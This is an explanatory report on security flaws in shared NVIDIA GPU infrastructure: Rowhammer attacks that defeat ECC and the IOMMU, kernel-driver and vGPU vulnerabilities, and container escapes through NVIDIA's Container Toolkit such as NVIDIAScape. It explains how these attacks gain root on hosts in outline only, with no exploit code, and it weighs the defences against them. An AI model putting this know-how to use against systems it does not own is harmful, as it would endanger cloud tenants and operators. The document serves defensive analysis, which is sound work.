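With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, or about one an hour. Each error ended every program on the card and left the card unusable until a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that a cloud machine needs about 20 minutes to recover, so an attacker who kept causing these errors could make it unavailable for nearly a quarter of the time. The A5000 would probably crash about three times as often, but this is an extrapolation from its results without ECC.

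The A6000 also replaces a row of memory with a spare after each such error, and each bank has eight spares. After the ninth error in one bank, which took 18 hours of hammering, the card marked itself as faulty and became eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty. A dishonest owner could cause these errors deliberately to get a new card. A tenant could also use up the spare rows in a card that belongs to someone else.

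### Root privileges with ECC on

Lin and colleagues gained root privileges on the host in two ways while ECC was on. The first used a triple bit flip that the GPU treated as a single flip and corrected wrongly. The GPU raised no alarm and the attacking program kept running, so the researchers could continue as in GPUBreach. This worked with the IOMMU on.

The second used double flips, which ECC did detect. The GPU did not stop the attacking program immediately, so the program could keep using the corrupted page table for about 10 milliseconds. This was too short for the GPUBreach method, but long enough to overwrite the host's record of the program's privileges if the IOMMU was off. The program kept its new privileges after the GPU stopped. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew where the host kept this record, and cited earlier work for this step.

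Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in positions that would suit such an attack. The single silent error was also usable. In both cases, the preparation took about four days and the final stage less than two minutes. The researchers were the only users of the machine, so these times may not apply to a card shared with other tenants.

A single silent error is therefore the only evidence that the IOMMU and ECC can fail when used together. It proves that the combination can fail, but one error is too few to estimate how often. The four banks made up only about 1% of the card's memory, so a longer search would probably find more such errors. An attacker would also cause many detected errors unless it took care to avoid them, and an alert operator might notice a GPU that kept crashing.

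| Attack | Card on which it worked | ECC | IOMMU | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Not relevant | Ability to damage a neighbour's model |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Control of GPU and host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 | Off | Off | Root privileges on the host |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Root privileges on the host |
| GPUThor, silent error | RTX A6000 | On | On | Root privileges on the host |
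| GPUThor, detected error | RTX A6000 | On | Off | Root privileges on the host |

Some press reports claim more than the experiment showed. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained root privileges on all four cards with ECC on. It also describes the study's 387 double flips as errors that occurred despite ECC, but the researchers counted them with ECC off. The same attack would very likely work on the A5000, which produced far more double flips than the A6000 and the only triple flips in that count. Success is less certain on the A4000 and A4500. They produced about a quarter as many double flips as the A6000, in half as much memory, so an attacker might need considerably longer.

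### Which GPUs and memory types researchers have tested

Most AI accelerators in data centres do not use the memory that failed in these experiments.

| Memory | GPUs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, RTX 3060 | Flips |
| GDDR6 | Laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40, Ada workstation cards | No flips in the Toronto group's tests |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips |
| GDDR7 | RTX 5090 and other Blackwell cards | Press reports of clean tests, but no detailed results |
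| HBM2 | A30 | No flips |
| HBM2e | A100 | No flips |
| HBM3 and HBM3e | H100, H200, Blackwell accelerators | No test in these studies |

Press reports about newer GPUs need particular caution. *GPUHammer* reports results only for the A6000, the A100 and the RTX 3080, but Wccftech's *Research Reveals GPUHammer’s Capability To Destroy AI Model Accuracy On GDDR6 Memory* also lists the RTX 5090 and the H100 among the GPUs on which researchers saw no flips. The paper mentions those two GPUs in a discussion of their built-in error correction, which the article probably mistook for a test. Tom's Hardware likewise reports failed attempts on GDDR7 cards. It is unclear who made those attempts, because Hu and colleagues describe their 25 cards as Ampere and Ada, and neither generation uses GDDR7.

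There is therefore no evidence that the H100 and its successors are vulnerable, but hardly any evidence that they are safe. The studies did not test AMD's accelerators either.

The clean results are only limited evidence that a card is safe. *GPUHammer* produced 8 flips in four banks of an A6000, and GPUThor produced about 57,000 because the researchers had learned how that card's memory defences worked. They have not done the same for HBM. The A100's clean result comes from the earlier, weaker method, and the A30's comes from the stronger one. Lin and colleagues accept that the cards without flips may not be vulnerable, but they think it equally possible that those cards have different defences and need a different attack.

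Flips in newer memory could also go unseen because HBM3 and GDDR7 chips have their own error correction, called on-die ECC, which repairs single flips before the rest of the GPU can detect them. According to *GPUHammer*, the A100's HBM2e has it too. An attacker would then need several flips close together to have any effect. Other researchers have already achieved this in DDR5, an ordinary computer memory with on-die ECC, so on-die ECC makes an attack harder but does not rule one out.

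The A100 and later server GPUs also handle errors better than the workstation cards. They can confine an unrepairable error to the program that triggered it, so other tenants should keep running. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip that the GPU does not detect would still let an attacker take over the host. The Next Web presents this argument as a finding that the attack "can still work on A100 server GPUs", but it depends on someone causing a triple flip in an A100, which nobody has yet reported doing.

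MIG and confidential computing might provide some protection even if HBM turned out to be vulnerable. *GPUHammer* notes that MIG gives tenants separate memory channels and that confidential computing gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine. An attacker's data would therefore not share a bank with a neighbour's, so the attacker could not damage the neighbour's weights directly. But this separation does not fully address later attacks, in which a program corrupts its own page tables. The researchers left for future work the question of whether MIG's hardware would still confine such a program.

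### NVIDIA's second notice and the remaining defences

The Toronto group told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and, at its request, kept the attack private until 25 August. NVIDIA published new guidance a few days before that date. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for scientific research, summarised it for its members. NVIDIA now recommends ECC and the IOMMU together and warns that ECC is not a complete defence by itself. It also advises operators to:

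- use data-centre products where they need more assurance;
- watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and rows that the GPU has retired;
- review which users and workloads share a GPU.

This is a change from 2025, when NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on ECC. According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route from the GPU to the host. "Substantially limit" is the safer claim, because the IOMMU blocks the attack that uses detected errors, but the attack that used a silent error succeeded with the IOMMU on.

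The recommendation to use data-centre products is sensible if it means GPUs with HBM. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA says the same attack caused no flips in the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested. But some data-centre products use GDDR6, so the label alone is not enough. One of these, the A10, withstood GPUThor even though it uses the same type of memory as the cards that failed. OSG's members have also used the RTX 2080 Ti, another GDDR6 card, for which neither NVIDIA nor the Toronto group reports a result.

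The flaw is in the memory chips, so no driver update can fully fix it. NVIDIA has not assigned it a CVE number, so an operator who relies on vulnerability scanners might never see a warning.

Monitoring is the most useful measure that operators can add to existing cards, but it has gaps. Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then almost stops rising. The GPU also counts a silent triple error as an ordinary repair and does not retire a row in response. Operators would have to react to the smaller errors that usually come first, which were frequent enough in the A6000 test to give plenty of warning.

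Software could also make it harder for an attacker to place valuable data in a weak cell. *GPUHammer* suggests that the driver could put a program's data in a different physical location each time it runs, which would force the attacker to repeat much of the preparation. The driver could also keep different users' data in separate regions of memory. Only NVIDIA can add these protections to its driver, and changing the location on each run might slow programs down by making the TLB less effective.

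The lasting remedies require new hardware. One is a stronger error-correcting code, such as Chipkill, which is designed to survive the failure of an entire memory chip, so it can repair many flipped bits at once. It would need more check bits and more bandwidth than the present scheme, which already reduces speed by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues therefore also recommend preventing the flips. Refresh Management gives the memory extra time to refresh its rows when activity is high. Per-row activation counting tracks all activations of each row, so an attacker cannot overwhelm it in the way that defeats Target Row Refresh. Some GDDR6X chips already use Refresh Management, which may be one reason the RTX 4090 showed no flips.

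## Flaws found in GPU drivers

GPUBreach used faulty memory chips to corrupt data that the GPU driver trusted. But an ordinary program sends data to the driver whenever it asks for GPU memory. If the driver mishandles such a request, the program may be able to take over the operating-system kernel, even on hardware with no defects.

### Why the driver is a boundary of its own

Windows, macOS and Linux all run the low-level part of the GPU driver inside the operating-system kernel, mainly for speed, so a mistake there can expose every user and container on the machine. The drivers are also very large, which leaves more room for mistakes. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues report in *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* that a single Linux GPU driver has more than three million lines of code.

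On Linux, programs send requests to the GPU driver through special files that represent the GPU. Bastide (2025), of the security company Quarkslab, notes that NVIDIA's driver lets unprivileged users open most of these files. NVIDIA intends the requests to come from its own closed-source libraries, but any program can send them directly, including in combinations the libraries would never produce.

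A container needs these files to use the GPU, so an operator cannot simply remove them. All the containers on a host share one driver, even under MIG.

Four kinds of mistake recur in the public records of driver flaws:

- In a use-after-free, the driver goes on using a piece of memory after releasing it, by which time an attacker may have filled it with other data. CVE-2026-24187, in NVIDIA's Linux driver, is an example.
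- In an out-of-bounds access, the driver reads or writes beyond the space it has set aside for some data. CVE-2026-24201, in NVIDIA's vGPU software, is an out-of-bounds write.
- In a race condition, the result depends on which of two operations happens first, so an attacker can profit by acting at the right moment. One such flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver could leak sensitive memory, according to the record of CVE-2026-24198 at MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE list.
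- With a missing authorisation check, the driver carries out a request without confirming that the program is entitled to make it. Cybersecurity Help's *Missing Authorization in NVIDIA Windows GPU Display Driver* puts CVE-2026-24190 in this class.

Safer programming languages and some new processors can catch most use-after-free and out-of-bounds errors automatically. They help much less with missing authorisation checks, because each memory access may be valid on its own.

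### Quarkslab's two flaws

NVIDIA has published the source code of its driver's Linux kernel modules since 2022, and has recommended these open modules for consumer and server hardware since 2024. Bastide manually reviewed how the modules allocate and manage memory, and found two flaws that an attacker could combine.

The first flaw (CVE-2025-23300) involved memory that belongs to no particular GPU. The driver's record of such memory leaves the GPU field empty, and one part of the driver used that field without checking it. This error makes the kernel kill the process that made the request. On its own, the flaw would only let a user cause crashes.

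The second flaw (CVE-2025-23280) made the crash more serious. The driver keeps a shared list of operations in progress. It stored each entry in temporary memory belonging to the process that started the operation, and removed the entry when the operation finished. When a crash interrupted the operation, Linux released that memory but the entry stayed on the list, so the driver later used memory it no longer owned.

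Bastide showed that an unprivileged process could use the pair to read and write the kernel's memory and become root. This is strong evidence about the driver but weaker evidence about clouds, because the test machine was a laptop running Ubuntu and the attack relied partly on features that a container on a server would not normally have. The attack would probably fail on a machine under constant heavy load. It also left most of the driver unusable, so anyone else using the GPU would notice a problem.

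NVIDIA fixed both flaws in October 2025. The driver now skips the steps that need a GPU when the memory has none, and the affected function keeps its list entry in memory that survives a crash. However, Bastide found that other functions still stored their entries in the old way. Another crash in one of those might make the second flaw exploitable again, though he did not test this.

Quarkslab reported the flaws to NVIDIA on 18 June 2025. NVIDIA replied in July that it could not reproduce them, but in August it promised fixes by mid-January 2026 and asked Quarkslab not to disclose the flaws until then. Quarkslab agreed to wait only until 23 October. NVIDIA released the fixes on 9 October, and Quarkslab published its analysis five days later.

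EGI coordinates computing centres for European researchers. Its *CRITICAL risk NVIDIA use-after-free vulnerabilities* (2025) rates the danger as critical, although it gives a severity score of only 7.0. The advisory notes that attack code was already public, which the score does not reflect. EGI gave its members until 24 October to patch or remove the software, or otherwise protect their machines. Members that did not respond risked suspension.

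### CUDA de Grâce

*CUDA de Grâce* (Palmiotti and Lovejoy, 2025) describes a kernel attack through NVIDIA's GPU drivers. Palmiotti and Lovejoy, of IBM's X-Force security research group, presented it at the Hexacon security conference in October 2025. The attack let a program escape its container and attack other tenants, so it is more directly relevant to AI clouds than Bastide's laptop experiment.

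A program that controls the host's kernel controls the boundaries around every container on that host, so the same control allows both the escape and the attack on other tenants. The conference summary describes the result as a complete compromise of AI cloud infrastructure. That description fits a single host whose tenants are separated only by containers, but a whole cloud has further boundaries, such as those around virtual machines with passthrough GPUs.

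NVIDIA has also credited the pair with finding a further flaw, CVE-2025-33219.

### NVIDIA's driver bulletins

When NVIDIA fixes flaws in its drivers, it publishes a bulletin that lists the affected versions and briefly describes each flaw's cause and the possible effects of an attack. The bulletins give far less detail than Bastide did, but they cover many more flaws.

In the same month that it fixed the flaws Quarkslab had reported, NVIDIA disclosed a race condition in its Linux driver that might let an attacker gain higher privileges (CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23282 (GCVE-0-2025-23282)* (2025)). The next set of fixes came in January 2026. *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* (Underhill, 2026) reported several high-severity flaws affecting Windows, Linux, and NVIDIA's products for virtual machines and cloud gaming.

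Two flaws in the bulletin of 19 May 2026 matter particularly for shared machines. CVE-2026-24187 is the use-after-free in the Linux driver and might let an attacker run code with higher privileges. CVE-2026-24190 affects Windows and Linux and gives a user improper access to GPU resources. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists their severity scores as 8.8 and 7.8.

These scores are near the top of the range for a local attack, though they look low for flaws that might give an attacker control of a whole machine. Under version 3.1 of the CVSS formula, a flaw that an ordinary local user can easily exploit, with the worst possible effects, scores 7.8, or 8.8 if the effects also reach beyond the component that contains the flaw. An operator who patches only flaws scored 9 or above would leave nearly all the flaws described here unpatched.

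TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14 flaws in the May bulletin, while Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) reports 15. The higher figure is probably right, because Cybersecurity Help lists the flaws one by one. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) gives the first fixed Linux versions as 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01, depending on the driver branch.

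The much longer bulletins of 30 September 2026 disclosed 114 flaws, 98 of them in the display driver, NVIDIA's name for its ordinary GPU driver. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 63 of the 98 were of high severity and 35 of medium. The 98 included use-after-free errors, out-of-bounds accesses and faulty access control, and some were in firmware rather than in the part of the driver that runs on the host.

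In November, researchers disclosed two more flaws, NvRoot and ForgePtr, in the same open modules that Bastide had studied. On 7 December, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-65152, which has a score of 8.8. Schock (2026) explains in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* that the Linux driver checked permissions incorrectly, so an ordinary user with access to the GPU could change memory that was shared with the host and supposed to be read-only. NVIDIA credits the discovery to Eric Daniels of Modal. The company rents out GPU computing and runs other people's code on its GPUs, so it has a strong reason to look for such flaws.

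The December fixes are in versions 580.196.11, 595.112.13 and 620.73.04, with a separate release for Tesla cards on the newest branch. Machines updated in May or September therefore needed another update. Schock adds that an update takes effect only after the operator restarts the machine or reloads the driver. On a busy GPU server this interrupts everyone's jobs, which gives operators a reason to delay. In May, OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) advised its members to update shared GPU systems and machines that run untrusted work first.

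### Flaws in the vGPU manager

Under vGPU, a flaw in a virtual machine's own driver should give an attacker control of only that virtual machine. A flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager, which runs on the host, is more serious because it might let a customer attack the host from inside a virtual machine.

NVIDIA has repeatedly fixed flaws in the manager. One of them, CVE-2025-23284, let a guest (the system inside a virtual machine) attack the host's side. The unofficial index *NVIDIA Product Security* lists another, a use-after-free, under the January 2026 bulletin. In May, NVIDIA fixed the out-of-bounds write mentioned earlier. Cybersecurity Help's *Out-of-bounds write in NVIDIA Windows GPU Display Driver* reports that this flaw could alter data, leak information or cause a crash, and records no public attack code.

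The most severe vGPU flaw so far was among the 114 flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in September. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that CVE-2026-47574, in the vGPU manager for Linux, scored 9.9. It was the only critical flaw of the 114. Subtracting the display-driver flaws from the totals leaves 13 high-severity and two medium-severity vGPU flaws.

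A flaw that requires local access cannot score more than 9.3 under CVSS 3.1. If NVIDIA used that version, a score of 9.9 means it treated the attack as possible over a network, perhaps because cloud customers reach their virtual machines that way. The attacker might still need an account on one of those machines, but in a public cloud anyone can rent a machine.

The manager also shares flaws with the ordinary driver. According to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)*, the use-after-free rated 8.8 affected the Linux driver, the guest driver and the manager. The record at GCVE, a public database of security flaws, lists affected versions of the manager on four virtualisation platforms, including VMware vSphere and Red Hat's. This suggests that the driver and the manager have code in common, so a single mistake could weaken both sides of the boundary. It does not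 prove that a guest could trigger the flaw in the manager.

vGPU is still probably safer than containers on a shared driver, because an attacker has to find a flaw that a guest can reach. But vGPU moves the problem to another large piece of NVIDIA software instead of removing it. An operator has to update the manager as promptly as the drivers inside the virtual machines, and customers cannot do this for themselves.

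### What the number of reported flaws can show

Most of the flaws behind the rise from about 15 in May to 114 in September had probably been in NVIDIA's software for some time. The count depends heavily on how hard people look, so the rise does not mean that the software became seven times as dangerous over the summer. For example, Chang (2017) found 16 flaws in NVIDIA's Windows drivers in a part-time project with Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers.

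Searching for flaws has become easier since then, because anyone can read the source code of the open modules and automated tools can help. In its acknowledgements, NVIDIA credits the discovery of one flaw in its products partly to Atuin, which it describes as an "Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine". Better tools might explain some of September's total, but NVIDIA could also have saved up fixes or searched its own code more thoroughly. The number of flaws that remain is unknown. A long bulletin may be good news for those who install the update, since attackers can no longer use the repaired flaws against them.

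For the same reason, NVIDIA's long lists do not show that its drivers are worse than AMD's or Intel's. AMD has had driver flaws too, such as the one in its Linux drivers that let a process read what another had left in global memory, though that flaw did not give an attacker the host's privileges. On phones, where other companies make the GPUs, Google found that attackers used nine Android flaws to gain higher privileges in 2023 before a fix existed, and that four of the nine were in GPU drivers. Metzger and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of Android driver flaws that found the same out-of-bounds and use-after-free errors. The whole industry uses this design and so probably shares the risk.

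Severity ratings are no more reliable than the counts. NVIDIA's bulletins describe what a successful attack "might lead to", and they often list nearly the same effects for each flaw. The entry for CVE-2026-24190 lists code execution, higher privileges, leaked information, altered data and a crash. Somebody would have to build the attack to find out which of these are practical. Cybersecurity Help rated every flaw in the May bulletin as low, including the one that NVIDIA scored at 8.8. The two organisations evidently use different scales, and neither rating is based on a published demonstration.

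The absence of known attacks is also easy to misread. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none", meaning that CISA knew of no attack and no public attack code at the time. The entry dates from the week after NVIDIA's bulletin, when few people would have had time to write attack code. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the South Korean provider NHN Cloud was attributing a breach to flaws in NVIDIA's drivers, though it did not identify them.

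### Splitting the driver into compartments

Fixing flaws one at a time leaves the driver with its kernel privileges, so the next flaw may be just as dangerous. At the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in October 2025, Metzger and colleagues at the University of Cambridge presented an attempt to remove those privileges. They moved a GPU driver out of the kernel and into an ordinary process, so an attacker who takes over the driver should gain only that process's permissions.

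If the researchers had moved the whole driver unchanged, an attacker who controlled it could still have bypassed the new boundary, because a driver that controls the GPU's page tables can direct the GPU to any memory. They therefore moved page-table management into a small separate component that the maker of the operating system would check, and denied the driver direct access to the hardware that translates the GPU's addresses. They kept the code that responds to urgent signals from the GPU in the kernel, because waking a separate process each time would take too long. That code runs in a restricted environment called eBPF.

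They built a second version using CHERI, a processor technology in which each pointer (a stored memory address) carries limits on the memory a program can access through it. A program can tighten these limits but not loosen them. The driver and the programs that use it can therefore share an address space without access to each other's data, so the processor does not have to change page tables when it switches between them.

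The researchers compared both versions with the usual arrangement, in which the driver stays in the kernel:

| Design | Average extra running time, computing | Worst case, computing | Average extra running time, graphics | Worst case, graphics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | 7.9% | 48.2% | 5.5% | 12.6% |
| CHERI compartment | 6% | 36.6% | 5% | 11.2% |

The average slowdown is similar to that of turning on ECC in a workstation card. Most of the security benefit doesn't require new hardware, since the separate-process design would work on a conventional computer. CHERI removes about a quarter of the extra running time for computing tasks, but the researchers expect CHERI itself to slow a production processor by 2% to 3%. Their measurements don't include that slowdown because their baseline machine already had CHERI. Sharing an address space also allows attacks that exploit how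 processors guess which instruction comes next, and the researchers propose a small change to the processor to prevent them.

The average may understate the slowdown for AI. The slowdown depends on how many GPU programs an application launches and how much of its time it spends computing. A language model launches thousands of these programs per reply. If each launch had to pass through the separate driver process, the slowdown could be closer to the worst case than to the average. A driver that handled many launches together might reduce it.

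The researchers' prototype is also far from being usable in a data centre. It ran Panfrost, an open driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, on Arm's experimental Morello computer, the only CHERI machine with a working GPU driver at the time. NVIDIA's software is different, and no one has published a comparable measurement for it. NVIDIA would probably have to do much of the work itself, since its driver depends on closed libraries and firmware.

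A separated driver would probably have contained Quarkslab's attack. The crash and the leftover list entry would have been inside the driver's own process, so the attacker could have corrupted that process but not the kernel. The same reasoning applies to the last stage of GPUBreach, in which the driver wrote out of bounds in the kernel. The design might also limit the damage from malicious code inserted into the driver before release, which the researchers treat as a threat alongside ordinary mistakes.

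The design would do less about a missing authorisation check. If the driver wrongly grants a program access to another tenant's GPU resources, the mistake is just as harmful when the driver runs in a separate process, unless it involves a page-table change that the vetted component refuses. The design also would not fix flaws in the GPU's firmware or protect tenants from a crash of the driver they share. Operators would still need to install updates promptly, but a late update would be less likely to lead to the compromise of the whole host.

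## Container escapes through NVIDIA's container software

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, like the GPU driver, is privileged software on the host. An attack on the driver starts from a program that is already running, but the toolkit runs earlier, while the host is preparing a container. Since 2024, researchers have found several flaws in the toolkit, and the worst let a container's author take full control of the host.

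### How a container gets access to a GPU

A container starts from an image, which is a package of files and settings that its author prepared in advance. An image cannot include everything a GPU program needs, because some libraries have to match the driver on the host. The toolkit supplies those. Wiz, a cloud security company that belongs to Google, describes what happens when a user starts a GPU container with Docker, a common program for running containers:

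1. Docker writes a definition of the container, and the toolkit adds an extra step to it, called a hook.
2. A standard program begins to build the container and then calls the hook.
3. The hook runs on the host with high privileges and makes the GPU's device files and libraries available inside the container.
4. The standard program applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the container's own software.

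The risk arises while the hook is running, because a privileged process on the host is handling files that the image's author chose, and some of the restrictions that will later confine the container are not yet in force. If the author can make the hook do something unintended, it does so with the host's privileges instead of the container's.

According to Wiz, the toolkit comes preinstalled in many AI platforms and virtual machine images, and NVIDIA's GPU Operator automatically installs and manages it across Kubernetes clusters.

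A host that is unreachable from the internet can still be at risk. A customer might upload the malicious image to an AI service, a developer might download it by mistake, or an attacker might tamper with a collection of images that a company trusts.

Wiz's researchers noticed that AI services often ran several customers' containers on one GPU, and wondered whether one customer could reach another's models, prompts or datasets through the shared chip. When they began studying NVIDIA's software, they saw so many potential ways to escape a container through the toolkit that they set the GPU research aside. A real attacker might well make the same choice, since a container escape gives access to far more than a timing signal does.

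### CVE-2024-0132: a race between check and use

The first flaw was in CUDA forward compatibility, which lets a container built for a newer version of CUDA run on a host with an older driver. The image carries its own compatibility libraries, and the toolkit has to put them where programs in the container will find them. The toolkit checked where the files were and used them a moment later. Wiz found that an image could make the files change between the two steps, so that the toolkit exposed the host's files instead of the container's. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

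The attacker could then read every file on the host, including other customers' data. Although this access was read-only, it let the attacker reach the service that manages the host's containers and use it to take over the machine.

Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA fixed it on 26 September in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit and version 24.6.2 of the GPU Operator. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) lists a severity score of 9.0, while OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) lists 8.3, mainly because its score assumes the attack is harder to carry out.

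Evidence from working services suggests that the attack was practical. Wiz found that it worked on several cloud providers, and that on some of them an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) names two of the affected companies: Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, and the cloud provider DigitalOcean. Both worked with Wiz to fix the problem. These findings are stronger evidence than a laboratory test, because the providers had configured the systems themselves and presumably meant them to withstand hostile customers.

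### CVE-2025-23359: the incomplete fix

NVIDIA's first fix did not fully remove the vulnerability. Yupeng (2025) writes in *CVE-2025-23359* that it blocked one way of redirecting the toolkit to the host's files, but an attacker could still win the race by another route. Yupeng credits the discovery to Lei Wang of Huawei, and Wiz writes that NVIDIA's own security team also realised the fix was incomplete. Wiz withheld the technical details of the original flaw until NVIDIA had fixed both vulnerabilities.

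The second flaw scored 8.3 and affected versions 1.0.0 through 1.17.3. Operators who had installed the September update therefore remained exposed until version 1.17.4, which was available by mid-February 2025.

That version also removed much of the risk. The toolkit no longer takes compatibility libraries from the container unless an operator allows it, according to NVIDIA's notes in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359*. NVIDIA offers a workaround for applications that need the feature, but warns that using it may make some containers harder to move between machines with different driver versions.

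After the repair, Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* described the incomplete fix again, and The Hacker News (2025) covered that report in April. MITRE's record of CVE-2025-23359 links to the news article, so Trend Micro was probably describing that flaw and not a third one. Trend Micro's researchers also found a separate problem in Docker on Linux that could make a host run out of resources.

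Wiz assumes an attacker who controls the container image, but according to the Zero Day Initiative's advisory (2025) on the second flaw, the attacker only needs to be able to run code inside a container. If that is right, an operator who approved every image but let customers run their own code in the containers would still have been at some risk.

### CVE-2025-23266: NVIDIAScape

The third flaw was simpler and did not involve a race. Programs read named settings, called environment variables, when they start, and some of these can change how a program behaves. The toolkit's hook took these settings from the container image, so an image's author could make the hook run the author's own code on the host as root. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the mistake to the type of hook NVIDIA chose, which inherits an image's settings unless configured not to.

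Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz demonstrated the attack in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks on current software. They won $30,000 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July and scored the flaw at 9.0. The fixes are in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator. Wiz's post lists Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable, but the copy of NVIDIA's bulletin in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) lists it as the fixed version.

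Wiz published a complete working exploit two days after the bulletin. The attack was simple and short enough that others could probably have worked it out from the updated code, but publication still left operators very little time to update before anyone could copy it. Those who could not update at once could turn off the vulnerable hook, which supports CUDA forward compatibility. All three flaws therefore involved the same feature, and operators who do not need it have good reason to leave it off.

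The Container Device Interface (CDI), another way of connecting GPUs to containers, avoided the code behind the first two flaws. Yupeng recommended it to anyone who could not update. But toolkit versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable to NVIDIAScape even in CDI mode.

The same bulletin disclosed CVE-2025-23267, which scored 8.5 and involved another hook that a specially made image could misdirect. NVIDIA lists altered data and a crash as possible effects. *CVE-2025-23267* (liyajie, 2025) describes it as a possible container escape. This is plausible because the earlier escapes also redirected the toolkit to the wrong files, but confirming it would require a working demonstration.

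### Further flaws in 2026

Attackers succeeded against the toolkit again at the next Pwn2Own Berlin, in May 2026. On the first day, a member of IBM's X-Force group who uses the name chompie exploited it with a single bug and won $50,000. A team from Interrupt Labs also tried that day but failed to get its attack working in time (Childs (2026), *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). Trend Micro, whose Zero Day Initiative runs the contest, warns that a successful attack on the toolkit could give access to the underlying host as well as the AI model.

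On 1 July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260, another race between check and use, which might let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. The timing suggests it could be the bug chompie used, but public records do not connect them. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so its customers had to install the update.

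Many operators get the toolkit from a Linux distribution instead of from NVIDIA, which can delay fixes. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists a fixed package dated 20 July, 19 days after the flaw became public.

| Flaw | Cause | Score | Toolkit version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Race between check and use | 9.0 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The same race, by another route | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
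| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | Hook accepted settings from the image | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | Hook followed misleading links in the image | 8.5 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Race between check and use | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

The return of the race condition in 2026 is discouraging because NVIDIA had known about this kind of mistake in the toolkit for almost two years. It suggests that such errors are easy to make in this design, though the earlier fixes may still have worked, since the new flaw may be in a different part of the code. As long as a privileged process has to work with files from an untrusted image, its programmers have to anticipate every way an attacker could use those files to mislead it.

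### The estimate that 37% of cloud environments were affected

SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that Wiz analysed more than 100,000 public cloud environments and predicted that about 37% of them could be vulnerable to NVIDIAScape. The Hacker News (2025) reported a less careful version of the claim, that NVIDIAScape "affects 37% of cloud environments", which it also attributed to Wiz.

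Neither article defines an "environment". If it means everything one company runs in a cloud, the figure would include a company with thousands of machines even if only one of them had an old toolkit. The figure does not measure the share of machines or GPUs that an attacker could take over.

The figure is probably close to the share of environments that have the toolkit at all. Nearly every earlier version had the flaw, so almost any environment with a toolkit that hadn't just been updated would have counted. This would also explain why Wiz's estimate for CVE-2024-0132, "over 35%", was so similar. (Trend Micro gives that estimate as 33%.) The small rise between the two years is weak evidence that clouds became less secure.

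Having the toolkit installed also doesn't necessarily put a machine in danger. The toolkit comes preinstalled on many machines, and some owners never use it. Wiz advises customers to find out where it is in use before deciding what to patch first. A company that runs only its own images on its own machines is at much less risk than a service that runs strangers' images side by side. Wiz considers such services the most exposed, but the 37% figure does not separate them from other users.

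Wiz sells software that finds vulnerable machines in its customers' clouds, and its post on NVIDIAScape includes a ready-made search for them. Wiz therefore has unusually good data, but also a commercial reason to present the problem as large. The sample probably consisted mainly of Wiz's customers, so it may not represent all cloud users. The estimate is good evidence that the toolkit is widespread, but weak evidence of how many organisations an attacker could have harmed.

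### What limits the damage

GPU memory protection did not fail in any of these cases. The attacks happen before the container's program has sent any work to the GPU, and they succeed even if nobody else is using it. But an attacker who gains root on the host can then undo that protection for every tenant on the machine.

Most of the safeguards against attacks on GPU memory therefore do not prevent container escapes. A container can still escape to a shared host when each container has its own MIG instance, or even its own GPU. Error-correcting code and clearing memory between programs do not prevent an escape either.

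Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, around each tenant. If the barrier is a virtual machine, the toolkit runs inside it, and an attacker who escapes the container controls only that machine. The operator can give the machine a GPU through passthrough or vGPU.

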